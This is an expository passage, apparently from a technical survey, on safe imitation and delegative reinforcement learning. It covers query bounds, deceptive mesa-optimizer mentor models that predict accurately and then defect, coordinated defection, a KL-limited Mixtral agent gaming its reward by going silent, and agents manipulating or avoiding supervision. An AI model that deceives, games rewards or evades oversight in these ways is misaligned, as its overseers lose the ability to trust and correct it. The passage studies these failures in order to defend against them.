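After 1,000 steps in one run, the true model gave a certain combination for the second client a probability of 0.22, but the imitator cautiously used 0.11. The lower value came from a model that was about four million times less likely than the best one but still in the plausible set, because α was 10⁻¹⁴.

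In this example, the probability that the true model ever leaves the plausible set is at most 531,441 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about 5 in a billion. The same limit applies to the probability that the imitator ever does something the employee would never do, such as sending the Michelin client to a restaurant without a star.

In the limit on the number of queries, C is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the limit over 32,768 steps is about 6 × 10¹⁹. The limit would be uninformative until the imitator had taken about 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps. A less cautious α would not solve this. Even if α equaled the prior weight, where the guarantee about the true model becomes empty, C would still be about 3 × 10²⁵.

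The limit on events that the employee would rarely cause is no better, because it is informative only if p is below about e^(−6×10¹⁹), a number with more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point. For example, a client could quit after a run of bad luck even if the employee made every choice, and the theorem does not usefully limit how much more often that happens with the imitator.

The gap arises because the query bound must hold for every class of mentor models, including classes in which each wrong model differs from the truth on a single occasion. In the travel agency, every answer gives information about four of the twelve probabilities, and wrong values quickly lose weight. The theorem does not use this structure. The simulation is good evidence that the imitator can ask rarely when the class is this simple, but it gives little idea of how often an imitator would ask a real editor.

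### Deceptive mentor models

Cohen presented the imitator in a 2021 post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The *inner alignment problem* is that a learning process may select a program, called a *mesa-optimizer*, that pursues goals of its own. Such a program could predict the mentor accurately for years to gain posterior weight, then make one false prediction that serves its goals, for example that the editor would now wipe the backups.

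Suppose the most likely model of the mentor is deceptive and predicts that the mentor would wipe the backups. An imitator that followed this model would wipe them. The conservative imitator asks the mentor instead, provided that the true mentor model is still plausible and gives wiping the backups zero probability. The mentor then does something else, and if the deceptive model was certain of its prediction, its weight drops to zero.

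Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that this could take too many queries. Suppose there are N mentor models, only one of them correct, and N decisions. On one decision, all the wrong models output the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong model classifies the correct action as catastrophic, while the rest agree with the true model. The imitator can't tell these cases apart, so it has to query the mentor about every decision. The number of queries can therefore grow in proportion to 1/w. For a detailed model of a human, Christiano thought w was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

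Cohen agreed that the dependence could be no better than this and that the proved bound was worse, but thought the example unrealistic. He expected most wrong models to make ordinary mistakes at first, so each answer from the mentor might eliminate at least half of their weight. The only wrong models left would be deceptive ones that otherwise predict perfectly, and the number of queries to the mentor would then depend on how their total weight compares with the true model's.

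Christiano and Cohen discussed the size of that ratio in the post's comments but did not settle it. Christiano suggested that if models are a trillion bits long, the true one might easily need 100 bits more than an effective deceptive one. With a prior that halves for every extra bit, the ratio would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which is far too many queries. Cohen's best guess was that deceptive models are longer, since they must compute both what the mentor would do and when to betray the user. Christiano replied that a short program can generate a long model of a human and then run it, so part of a program can be longer than the whole.

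Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm that asks the mentor less often. It assumes that the true model has a prior weight of at least w, that all deceptive models together have a prior weight of at most m, and that a decision supported only by honest models is safe. In the simplest version, there are two actions and each model predicts one of them with certainty. The agent takes an action if the models that predict it, among those not yet ruled out, outweigh the others by more than m, because the deceptive models can't then have decided the result. It also acts if all the remaining models agree. Otherwise it asks the mentor.

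While the surviving weight is much greater than m, each query removes about half of it. After that, each query removes at least one model of weight w or more. The total is roughly log₂(1/m) + m/w queries. If m is 0.001 and w is one in a million, that is about 1,010 queries, compared with about a million in Christiano's example. Christiano accepted the argument for mentors who never act at random, and expected something like (m/w)² queries for those who sometimes do. But he thought there was a significant probability that m/w is 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

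Deceptive models might also coordinate. Evan Hubinger imagined models that imitate the mentor perfectly until the true model is no longer plausible, and then defect together. Cohen answered that a small enough α makes this very unlikely. Koen Holtman gave an example that shows how small α has to be. In it, a person with a hammer will smash the agent if it misbehaves. There are 10¹⁰ equally likely mentor models, and all the wrong ones behave well until the person is distracted, then choose to kill the person.

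With α = 10⁻⁴, the plausible set holds only 10⁴ models. All the models are tied, so the true model has about a one-in-a-million chance of being in the set. If it isn't, the models in the set agree and the imitator kills the person without asking. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, every model is plausible and the imitator asks. The theorem is consistent with this, because for α = 10⁻⁴ and w = 10⁻¹⁰ its lower bound on the probability of safety is far below zero.

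Hubinger first objected that the post assumed the problem away by treating the learner as a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the objection after Rohin Shah pointed out that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which can select a deceptive model just as other kinds of training can. Hubinger still thought most of the danger came from the ways real training differs from Bayesian updating. Real training tends to find one easily reached model, whereas the imitator needs a collection that includes the true one. Vlad Mikulik added that an ensemble of trained networks could share the same errors. Cohen replied that the claimed solution covered only idealized Bayesian reasoning.

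That description is fair, and it means the post's title is too strong. The theorem shows that a deceptive hypothesis need not defeat a learner if the true hypothesis is available, α is small enough and someone can answer all the queries. The theorem also covers only a model's predictions. Kosoy noted that a malicious program might instead do damage through the physical side effects of running it, and the imitator has no defense against that.

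Adam Shimi raised a more practical objection, that an imitator can't do much better than the person it imitates. If another kind of AI could, developers would have a strong incentive to abandon imitation. One response is to train an agent for reward and use the imitator only to limit what the agent does.

### Why staying close to an ordinary imitator is not enough

Developers already limit language models in this way. They first train a *base model* to predict text written by people, then train it further for reward, penalizing the new agent for departing from the base model. They usually measure this departure by the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the new agent's probability of a behavior and the base model's, averaged over the behavior that the new agent produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the new agent might do something that the base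 model would never do, the KL divergence is infinite.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that this protection fails when the base model only imitates a trusted person. Suppose an editor never sends the fatal command, but an imitator trained on limited data gives it a 1 percent probability. An agent that also sends it 1 percent of the time has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite one from the editor. The imitator may still be a good predictor by the usual standard, since the divergence from the editor to the imitator is only about 0.01 nats.

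Their main theorem shows how a reward-seeking agent can exploit such errors. It assumes a Bayesian imitator that considers every mentor model a computer program could run, with a prior that halves for every extra bit of program length. For each mentor model, this class also contains a copy that behaves identically until some new event E, then acts to earn nearly the most reward possible. The copy's program is D bits longer because it must describe E, the reward and the search for a good policy.

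As with the pessimistic agent's copies of the world, no data can count against these copies before E happens, so at that point they still hold at least about 2^(−D) of the posterior weight. If the agent then switches to nearly optimal behavior, its total KL divergence is at most about D bits, however long it continues. If D is 50, that is about 35 nats. A designer who allowed 0.01 nats for each of a million actions would allow 10,000 nats in total, almost 300 times what the agent needs.

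Copies protect the pessimistic agent because it plans for the worst case. An ordinary imitator averages over its models, so copies of the mentor that change their behavior after E make it more likely to take actions the mentor would never take.

More training data barely helps because, although it rules out events that have already happened, simple new events keep occurring. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

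### A teacher who stops talking

The same researchers looked for this effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on another model's rating of how positive the reply was. Mixtral was also the base model, and the agent's design kept its total KL divergence from the base model within a fixed budget over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

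With a budget of 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which scored 0.5. The agents used much of their budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so continuing it used little more of the budget. The agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With a budget of 10 nats, agents were silent less consistently.

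A language model that judged pairs of transcripts preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85 percent. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without changing the total budget, the share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent. A smaller budget per token therefore did not bring the agent's behavior closer to the base model's.

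Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations (roughly 1 in e¹⁰) would have a teacher repeatedly ignoring a student who writes things like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the 10-nat agents were more than 10 nats away from the people whose text Mixtral had learned from, but this rests on a guess about the training data, not a measurement. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behavior that people would avoid, while staying close to the imitator's own predictions. The theorem also requires that the behavior that earns the most reward is usually simple. Silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded here, but the experiment does not test whether that is usually the case.

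### The repair and its price

The proposed repair replaces the ordinary imitator with the conservative one. As long as the true mentor model is plausible, the lowest probability of any action is no higher than the mentor's. Since a smaller probability in the base model makes the KL divergence larger, for any agent,

divergence from the mentor ≤ divergence from the conservative imitator

An agent that stays within 20 nats of the conservative imitator is therefore also within 20 nats of the real mentor. If the mentor would never send the fatal command, the agent can't send it either, however much reward it would bring. Models that predict the mentor will start seeking reward after E no longer matter, because an action must also be possible under the true model.

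Acting alone uses up some of the agent's KL budget whenever the plausible models disagree. In the folder example, the lowest probabilities add up to 0.7, so an agent that always acted alone would have a KL divergence of at least −ln 0.7, or about 0.36 nats, for that step. About 56 such steps would use up a budget of 20 nats. If every action had zero probability under at least one plausible model, taking any action alone would exceed any finite budget.

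Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to choose an action and, ideally, ask the mentor instead. They cite the finite sum of cubed query probabilities as encouraging, though the travel agency example shows how little this bound guarantees about the number of queries. They had no practical way to compute the conservative imitator for a language model, so their experiment tested the problem but not their solution. Even a perfect version would limit how far the agent could improve on people. They expect it to allow "decently-superhuman performance", but not the best that an unrestricted agent could achieve.

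## What the mentor has to know: delegation in environments with traps

The conservative imitator can't do much better than its mentor. Kosoy designed an agent that tries to match the best possible policy, even when the environment has traps and the mentor chooses poorly most of the time. But the proof covers a much smaller set of environments and assumes more about the mentor.

The environment is a finite *Markov decision process*. It has a limited number of states, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent always sees which state it is in and knows how much reward each state gives, but doesn't know where actions lead. The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each pairing a world model with a model of the mentor, so the mentor's choices are evidence about the world.

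### One interval of the algorithm

The agent divides time into intervals of T steps. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis at random according to the posterior weights, a method called *posterior sampling*. At each step it then does the following.

1. It finds the action that would be best in the current state if the drawn hypothesis were true.
2. It checks this action against every remaining hypothesis. If the mentor might take the action under all of them, the agent takes it.
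3. Otherwise it queries the mentor, and observes both the mentor's choice and the new state.
4. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule and removes any hypothesis whose weight is below a threshold η.
5. If it has removed the drawn hypothesis, it spends the rest of the interval on actions that the mentor might take under every remaining hypothesis, and queries when there are none.

An action counts as safe if the mentor might take it. Suppose the agent on the server has two hypotheses. In the first, the recycling bin works, deleting old folders is best, and the editor deletes 30 percent of them and compresses the rest. In the second, the bin is broken, deletion is a trap, and the editor always compresses.

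When the agent draws the first hypothesis, it plans to delete the folder. Under the second hypothesis, the editor would never delete it, so the agent asks. If the editor deletes the folder, the weight of the second hypothesis drops to zero and the agent deletes folders without asking from then on. If the editor compresses it, the weight of the first hypothesis falls from 0.5 to about 0.41. After 13 such answers in a row, that weight is below η = 0.01, so the agent removes the hypothesis and always compresses. The agent therefore asks at most 13 times.

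From one deletion by the mentor, the agent can learn whether deletion is safe for every folder on the server. In the comments on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy stressed that the agent doesn't need to have seen the mentor act in exactly the same state. The regret bound therefore grows with the number of hypotheses rather than the number of states.

### Why the questions run out

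Let ε be the mentor's minimum chance of taking a best action. When the agent queries because its planned action failed the check, the drawn hypothesis has a weight of at least η and gives the mentor a chance above ε of taking that action. Some other hypothesis, also with a weight of at least η, gives it no chance at all. The mentor's choice helps to separate the two. Kosoy proves that each query reduces the agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy, by an average of at least

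η · ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1))

The agent starts with an entropy of ln N, and entropy can't fall below zero. Dividing ln N by the reduction per query therefore gives an upper bound on the expected number of queries over the agent's lifetime. With ten hypotheses, five actions, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the bound is about 6,060.

This argument depends on removing unlikely hypotheses, because a query that tests a rival hypothesis with a tiny weight yields almost no information. But the agent may remove the true hypothesis by mistake, and then neither the limit on queries nor the protection from traps applies. Averaged over which hypothesis is true, the probability of this mistake is at most η(N − 1), or 9 percent in the example. Lowering that bound to 1 percent requires an η of about 0.0011, which raises the limit to about 54,500 queries.

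Finite-time bounds are possible here partly because the hypothesis class is finite. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017) shows that with infinitely many hypotheses, regret still tends to zero as the agent plans further ahead. But this result, like the one for the pessimistic agent, gives no rate of convergence.

### What the regret bound depends on

The discount factor γ sets the agent's planning horizon, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, and whichever hypothesis is true,

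regret ≤ C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1) · (1 − γ)]^(1/4)

Here A is the number of actions and C is a constant that Kosoy does not specify. The quantity τ measures how large the loss from a recoverable mistake can be, averaged over the hypotheses. It is related to the *mixing time*, the time the environment takes to settle into its long-run pattern under the best policy. If the distance from that pattern shrinks by at least a fifth at every step, and the pattern has no cycles, τ is at most about 10.

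If N = 10, ε = 0.1, A = 10, τ = 10 and C = 1, the bound is informative only for horizons above about 500 million steps. Guaranteeing a regret of 0.1 takes a horizon of 5 trillion steps, or 160 years at a thousand steps per second. A large hypothesis class lengthens these horizons much more than a poor mentor does. Doubling the number of hypotheses makes them more than 64 times as long, while a mentor who takes the best action 1 percent of the time instead of 10 percent makes them only 5.5 times as long.

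Designers have to choose the horizon in advance, because η and T depend on it. If they make it 10,000 times as long, η falls to a tenth of its previous value and the limit on queries rises about tenfold.

### From a nearly rational mentor to a merely sane one

The first version, Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), covers environments of any kind. The agent does not see the rewards and has to infer from the mentor's choices what is worth doing. The mentor must therefore know both the world and the reward, and must choose almost rationally. An action that gives up a fraction x of the long-run value can be at most e^(−ρx) times as likely as the mentor's most likely action. Here ρ measures the mentor's rationality and has to grow faster than t^(2/3), where t is the planning horizon.

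Kosoy gave a small example with three actions in the comments. One is a trap that gives zero reward forever, one wastes a single step, and one earns a reward of 1. The agent doesn't know which is which, so it has six hypotheses.

If the horizon t is a million steps, t^(2/3) is 10,000, and if ρ is ten times that, it is 100,000. Wasting a step loses only a millionth of the value, so the mentor can be up to e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, times as likely to take the wasteful action as the good one. The mentor may then take the good action only 52.5 percent of the time. Entering the trap loses all the value, so the mentor does that with probability at most e^(−100,000).

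The agent first asks the mentor about 10,000 times. It should see the mentor choose the good action about 5,250 times and the wasteful one about 4,750 times. That gap is five times its standard deviation, so the agent can be confident which action the mentor prefers, and it repeats that action from then on. Over the million steps, the agent averages a reward of about 0.995, compared with 0.525 for the mentor.

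The exponent 2/3 reflects how slight the mentor's preference can be. At the minimum rationality, the good action is more likely by a factor of only about 1 + t^(−1/3). Detecting a preference of size x takes on the order of 1/x² observations, which here is t^(2/3). A commenter explained the same exponent for the general theorem. Suppose the agent acts alone only when it expects to lose less than t^(−1/k)/ρ. Over t steps, it can lose about t^(1−1/k)/ρ by acting alone. It also asks up to t^(2/k) times, losing about 1/ρ each time. The two losses grow equally fast when k = 3. Each is then about t^(2/3)/ρ, which vanishes only if ρ grows faster than t^(2/3).

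By October 2017, Kosoy had replaced the nearly rational mentor with a "merely sane" one. The 2019 paper defines a sane mentor by two conditions, which must hold in every state:

- The mentor takes only actions that lose no value in the long run.
- The mentor takes some best action with a probability greater than ε.

A sane mentor can waste 99 percent of all steps. Under this weaker assumption, the agent has to see the rewards, the environment has to be a finite Markov decision process, and total regret can grow as t^(3/4) instead of t^(2/3). The first condition on the mentor is still strict, because a mentor violates it if there is any chance, however small, that it takes an action that permanently lowers the reward by 1 percent.

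In the 2017 post, Kosoy called a version of this assumption unrealistic for humans. The assumption also rules out an important use of such agents, because a mentor who can already avoid every catastrophe doesn't need an agent's help to do so. *New paper* (2019), a note from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a variant in which the agent can avert catastrophes that the mentor could not.

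In Kosoy's example, averting the catastrophe takes a plan of n yes-or-no choices. The mentor would recognize the right plan but can find it only by trial and error. For n = 30, this search takes about a billion steps. If the catastrophe has a 1 in 24 million chance of striking at each step, the mentor will almost certainly be too late. An agent that knew the plan would need about 30 steps and run a risk of about one in a million. The theorem guarantees far less, because its upper bound on the agent's risk shrinks only as n^(−1/4), which is 0.43 for n = 30 before multiplying by any constant factor.

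These steps follow a method Kosoy described in comments on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, an explanation of this research for non-specialists. The method is to start with as many simplifying assumptions as necessary and then relax them. A later scheme assumes even less about the mentor, though a commenter noted that it requires people to give well-calibrated estimates of their chances of success.

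### Objections on the forum

A commenter named Tom asked how the inverse version could be safe if the mentor merely favors better actions. He argued that such a mentor has some chance of entering a trap at each query, so the agent would enter one with positive probability and have regret proportional to time. Kosoy replied that the mentor's policy and the agent's both depend on the horizon t, and that the probability of a trap falls to zero as t grows. For example, a trap probability of 1 percent at every horizon gives an expected loss of about t/100, while a probability of 1/√t gives a loss of only about √t.

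The reply is correct, but it requires the mentor to be more careful when the agent plans further ahead. A mentor who weighs all future reward would be more careful, because a trap loses more reward over a longer horizon, but one who hits the wrong key once in 10,000 attempts would keep doing so at the same rate.

Cohen objected that the "merely sane" result seemed to apply only to ergodic environments, where the agent can always recover, because a line in the proofs assumes that every state is reachable from the starting state. Kosoy did not reply under the post, but the objection confuses being able to reach every state from the start with being able to recover from every state. In the simplest example in Kosoy's paper, one action keeps the agent in the first state, and the other sends it to a second state that it can never leave. Both states are reachable from the start, yet the second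 is a trap, and the theorem covers this case.

Recoverability is a more serious problem outside finite Markov decision processes. In the 2019 discussion, Kosoy suggested assuming that the mentor never strays so far from the best course that getting back would take too long. Someone objected that in the real world "this is usually impossible". Kosoy answered that most reasonable-looking actions have no very important irreversible consequences. If so, the assumption and the guarantee would both be approximately true.

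That answer is plausible for single actions, but small losses can add up, as in an example Kosoy constructed in 2017. An agent repeatedly chooses between actions a and b until it commits, and then collects rewards for as many steps as it spent choosing. Its reward per step is the share of its choices that were a in one world, and the share that were b in the other. Each wrong choice loses only one step's reward, so a mentor who tosses a coin between a and b seems sane. But that mentor behaves the same way in both worlds, and the agent cannot tell the worlds apart until it has committed, so in at least one of them it must expect to lose at least half the reward.

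### What each proposal assumes

The proposals so far differ both in what the mentor must do and in what the agent achieves in return.

| Agent | Assumption about the mentor | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Knows-what-it-knows learner | Reveals the true output when asked | Accurate answers |
| Pessimistic agent | Follows a policy in the hypothesis class, at any level of skill | Eventually performs about as well as the mentor |
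| Conservative imitator | Follows a policy in the hypothesis class, at any level of skill | Rarely causes what the mentor would almost never cause |
| Plaut and colleagues | Chooses actions that also suit similar situations | Total risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's |
| Kosoy's inverse version | Knows the world and the reward, and rarely makes costly mistakes | Approaches the best policy |
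| Kosoy's later version | Never enters a trap, and sometimes takes a best action | Approaches the best policy |

A guarantee relative to the mentor is only as good as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so a mentor who is 99.9 percent safe per round has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds. An agent that matched this mentor would have the same chance.

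Kosoy's agent can improve on its mentor by combining actions that the mentor rarely takes. If an editor takes each of three actions once in a thousand times, they perform the whole sequence once in a billion times, but the agent may perform it every day. This is harmless under Kosoy's assumptions, because the best long-run value is still achievable after each action. With a real editor, the third action might be safe only because the first two almost never come before it.

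### How real mentors fall short

All of these guarantees are mathematical, and the mentor in the simulated travel agency was a program. These results show how much damage the mistakes that the theorems rule out could do, but not how often people make them.

A mentor's slip is especially dangerous for Kosoy's agent. Suppose the recycling bin is broken and the editor deletes one folder by accident. The true hypothesis gave that choice a probability of zero, so the agent discards the hypothesis and starts deleting folders itself. An editor who answers 6,060 queries and makes such a slip once in 10,000 answers on average has a 45 percent chance of making at least one. The conservative imitator copes better because its true model of the editor can include an occasional slip. In 2019, Kosoy mentioned an extension that allows the mentor a small probability of losing long-term value.

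A mentor may also fail to see a harm that takes years to appear. For the inverse version, Kosoy proved that the agent approaches the best policy given the mentor's beliefs, provided it is right to treat those beliefs as calibrated. Kosoy argues that this is the most anyone can expect, since nobody can guarantee a good result that depends on unavailable knowledge. But if the editor wrongly believes the bin works, the agent may act on this belief far more often than the editor did.

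In the theorems, a query takes one step like any other action, and nothing changes until the mentor replies, so slow answers don't matter. In the three-action example, 10,000 answers at ten seconds each take about 28 hours, while the other 990,000 steps take less than 17 minutes at a thousand steps per second. An agent whose surroundings keep changing may not be able to wait even ten seconds.

Those 28 hours of questions would also exhaust the editor. Kosoy points out that asking everything at the start is specific to this example, but the 2019 theorem assumes that the mentor's choices depend only on the current state. Tiredness would therefore have to be part of the state, and the mentor would have to stay sane when tired. If the slip rate rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 after the first 1,000 answers, the chance of at least one slip within 6,000 answers would be over 99 percent.

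Finally, the agent can influence the mentor. Kosoy calls a state *corrupt* if the mentor or the reward signal is no longer reliable there, for example because the agent has manipulated the editor. The proof replaces all corrupt states with a permanent state of zero reward, so the agent avoids corruption as it would any other trap. MIRI notes that this protects both the reward and the mentor's advice from tampering. But this approach requires that the mentor's own actions never lead to a corrupt state. If each answer makes the editor a little more tired or trusting, the queries could lead to one.

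The mentor must also be sane in situations that only the agent would create. An agent might convert half an archive to an unfamiliar format and then ask for help. The mentor, an editor who would never have started the conversion, may not know which next step is safe. Kosoy suggests that mentors record their reasoning in a diary before they act on complicated plans. Since the agent does only what the mentor might do, it would also have to write an explanation that the mentor could have written. Kosoy doesn't consider this sufficient, because the agent could list every argument for a plan and none against it.

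Whether a trained agent responds to supervision depends partly on its learning algorithm. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt analyzed how common algorithms respond when a supervisor changes the agent's actions. They found that some completely ignore the changes while others adapt to them. An agent that adapts could learn to prefer situations where nobody intervenes.

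For harm that builds up gradually, Kosoy proposes limiting how far the agent's behavior may depart from the mentor's. In a strict version, no course of events could be more than, say, 100 times as likely under the agent as under the mentor. If the mentor had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the archive, the agent's chance would be at most 1 in 10,000. But the agent has only a model of the mentor, so designers would have to measure the departure from the conservative imitator instead, for the reason Cohen and colleagues gave. This would require more queries to the same fallible mentor.

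## Asking when a situation is unlike any seen before

Kosoy's agent needs a short list of hypotheses about the world. The pessimistic agent and the imitator need posterior weights that nobody can compute for a realistic class of hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues designed an agent that doesn't use world models. It measures how far its current situation is from those in which the mentor has already shown it what to do, and asks the mentor when the distance is too large. If the editor had already compressed a very similar folder on the server, the agent might compress an unlabelled one without asking.

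### A product of chances that nobody observes

In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input x, such as a description of a folder, and either chooses an action y or queries the mentor. If it queries, it learns which action the mentor's fixed policy π takes for x and takes the same action. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened earlier.

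The agent tries to maximize the product of its payoffs, because that product is its probability of getting through all T rounds safely. Its regret is

(product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs)

If the editor would get through the run with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.97, the regret is 0.02. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. They suggest avoiding high-stakes applications without a mentor who is almost always safe.

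The agent never observes a payoff. Someone watching the server can see that it survived a command, but not that the command had a 0.1 percent chance of destroying it. The agent learns only from queries, so the payoffs can't influence what it does. A single run therefore satisfies the guarantee for every payoff function that meets the assumptions. One such function could describe lost files and another leaked files, and the designers don't have to write down either.

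### Borrowing an answer from a similar case

The agent can use the mentor's answers elsewhere because of an assumption called *local generalization*. It treats each input as a point in n-dimensional space and requires a constant L such that, for all inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The left side compares two actions in situation x, the one the mentor would take there and the one the mentor took in the similar situation x′. Suppose two folders are 0.01 apart, L is 2, and the editor has compressed the second. If the agent compresses the first, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is within 0.02 of what the editor's own choice would give.

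If the mentor would take the same action in both situations, the left side is zero, no matter how much the dangers differ. So the assumption restricts only pairs of situations in which the mentor would act differently.

Local generalization holds with the constant 2L if the mentor always takes the safest action and each action's payoff changes by at most L times the distance between inputs. At x′, the mentor's choice is at least as safe as any other action. Moving from x to x′ and back changes payoffs by at most L times the distance each way, which gives the factor of 2.

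### Many small risks

Local generalization alone is not enough to make it safe to ask less and less often. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization and still prove that asking less and less often leads to near-certain catastrophe in the worst case, with regret approaching 1 as the time horizon T grows.

In this construction, inputs are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The range is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The mentor's answer in one section therefore gives no information about which action is safe in any other.

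Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, and L is 1. At least 9,000 sections never receive a query, and the agent can only guess in those, so it takes the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. Each mistake has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and the average is 1 in 40,000. But the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

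The number of sections must lie between the number of queries and the number of rounds. With only 1,000 sections, the agent could ask once in each. With a million, each mistake would do so little harm that even an agent that was always wrong would survive with a probability of at least about 61 percent. If the query rate falls to zero, a suitable number always exists. The theorem holds even for an agent that knows L and the entire sequence of inputs in advance.

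The construction needs a mentor whose policy can switch back and forth without any pattern, and more often as T grows. The set of all such policies has infinite VC dimension. A guarantee is possible if the mentor's policy comes from a simpler class that the agent knows.

### Few mistakes, each of them small

The agent that Plaut and colleagues propose keeps a weight for every policy in a finite list that approximates this class. In each round it does the following.

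1. It draws a policy at random in proportion to the weights and notes the action that the policy proposes.
2. With a small probability p, it queries the mentor whatever the proposal is, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently.
3. It finds the nearest recorded input at which the mentor took the proposed action. If that input is farther away than a set threshold, the agent queries the mentor and records the answer.
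4. If it has not queried the mentor, it takes the proposed action.

The first two steps are a version of Hedge, a learning algorithm that Freund and Schapire published in 1997. The third step checks whether a situation is unfamiliar by comparing the agent's proposed action only with past cases of the same kind of action. Even if the editor compressed a nearly identical folder, the agent may delete this one only if the editor deleted something similar.

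The agent needs both Hedge and the familiarity check. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes (actions that differ from the mentor's) low, but a single mistake could be fatal. The familiarity check limits the extra risk of each mistake to L times the threshold, but it doesn't limit the number of mistakes. With L = 1 and a million rounds, keeping the total extra risk below 1 percent by this check alone would require a threshold of one in 100 million. Even a line of length 1 contains 100 million intervals that short, so the agent could end up asking the mentor in nearly every round.

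Together, the two parts limit the total extra risk to the number of mistakes times the largest risk from any single mistake. The proof gives explicit numbers for a finite list of policies that includes the mentor's. The table assumes 1,000 policies, two actions, inputs on a line of length 1, and L = 1.

| Rounds | Expected mistakes, at most | Extra risk per mistake, at most | Total extra risk, at most | Share of rounds with a query, at most |
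|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,382 | 1 in 10,000 | 13.8% | about 12% |
| 1 billion | 13,816 | 1 in 1 million | 1.4% | about 3.4% |
| 1 trillion | 138,155 | 1 in 100 million | 0.14% | about 1.0% |

From each row to the next, the agent makes up to ten times as many mistakes, but each one is a hundred times less dangerous, so the total risk falls as well as the average risk per round.

This happens because the designers choose p and the threshold to suit the length of the run. Within a run, the risk only accumulates. From its first round, an agent built for a billion rounds has to be a hundred times stricter about similarity than one built for a million.

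The number of queries stays limited even though the inputs that fail the familiarity check can be close together. The agent may ask about a folder right next to a recorded one because it was about to take a different action from the one recorded there. Plaut and colleagues therefore count the queries in which the agent's proposal was wrong separately, and the limit on mistakes also limits these. When the proposal was right, any two recorded inputs with the same mentor action must be farther apart than the threshold, and only a limited number of such points fit into a bounded space.

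In n dimensions, the extra risk is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. With more than two actions, the agent runs one copy of the algorithm per action, which multiplies both bounds by the number of actions.

### Which mentors the guarantee covers

The theorem holds even when an adversary chooses the inputs freely, provided the class of policies has finite Littlestone dimension, the mistake limit introduced with knows-what-it-knows learning. If the class has only finite VC dimension, the inputs must be *smoothed*, which means the adversary chooses a probability distribution for each input and can give no region more than 1/σ times its share under a uniform distribution. With σ = 0.1, a region that covers 1 percent of the space can receive at most 10 percent of the probability.

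Ordinary online learning, where mistakes are tolerable, already relies on these conditions. Plaut and colleagues conclude that if an agent can learn a policy class when there is no risk of catastrophe, it can also learn that class when there is such a risk by asking for help.

Some problems are easier here than in ordinary online learning. A knows-what-it-knows learner could not solve the file-transfer problem, in which any transfer above an unknown size crashes the server. But suppose the risk of a crash rises gradually above that size, by at most 1 percentage point for every hundredth of a terabyte. Mistakes near the limit then add little risk. A simpler algorithm divides the range into g short intervals, asks the mentor once in each and repeats the answer there. It splits any interval that has come up T/g times.

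If the editor switches from one action to another at a single size, the extra risk is at most 4T/g², and the agent asks at most 5g times. For T = 1,000,000 transfers and g = 20,000, the extra risk is at most 1 percent and the agent asks at most 100,000 times. These bounds hold wherever the inputs come from.

The problem is hopeless again if any wrong action can be fatal. Plaut and colleagues consider a mentor who takes a special action in one hidden section of the input space and the ordinary action everywhere else. Any mistake is certain to cause catastrophe. With a million random inputs, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, an agent has about a 90 percent chance of causing catastrophe in the worst case. The policy class is simple and the inputs are as smooth as possible, so the failure must come from the lack of local generalization.

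Although the agent has no model of the world, it still depends on a form of realizability, because the mentor's policy must belong to the known class. If it doesn't, the agent may go on making mistakes forever. Even then, the extra risk in each round can't exceed L times the threshold, because the familiarity check doesn't use the class. A Bayesian guarantee has no such fallback when the true model is missing. But the per-round limit gives weak protection over a long run. In the million-round example, an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 in every round would make catastrophe almost certain.

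The algorithm as written also has to update a weight for every policy on its list. For a class of VC dimension 10 and the settings of the million-round example, the theorem allows for up to about 10⁵⁶ policies.

### When actions change what comes next

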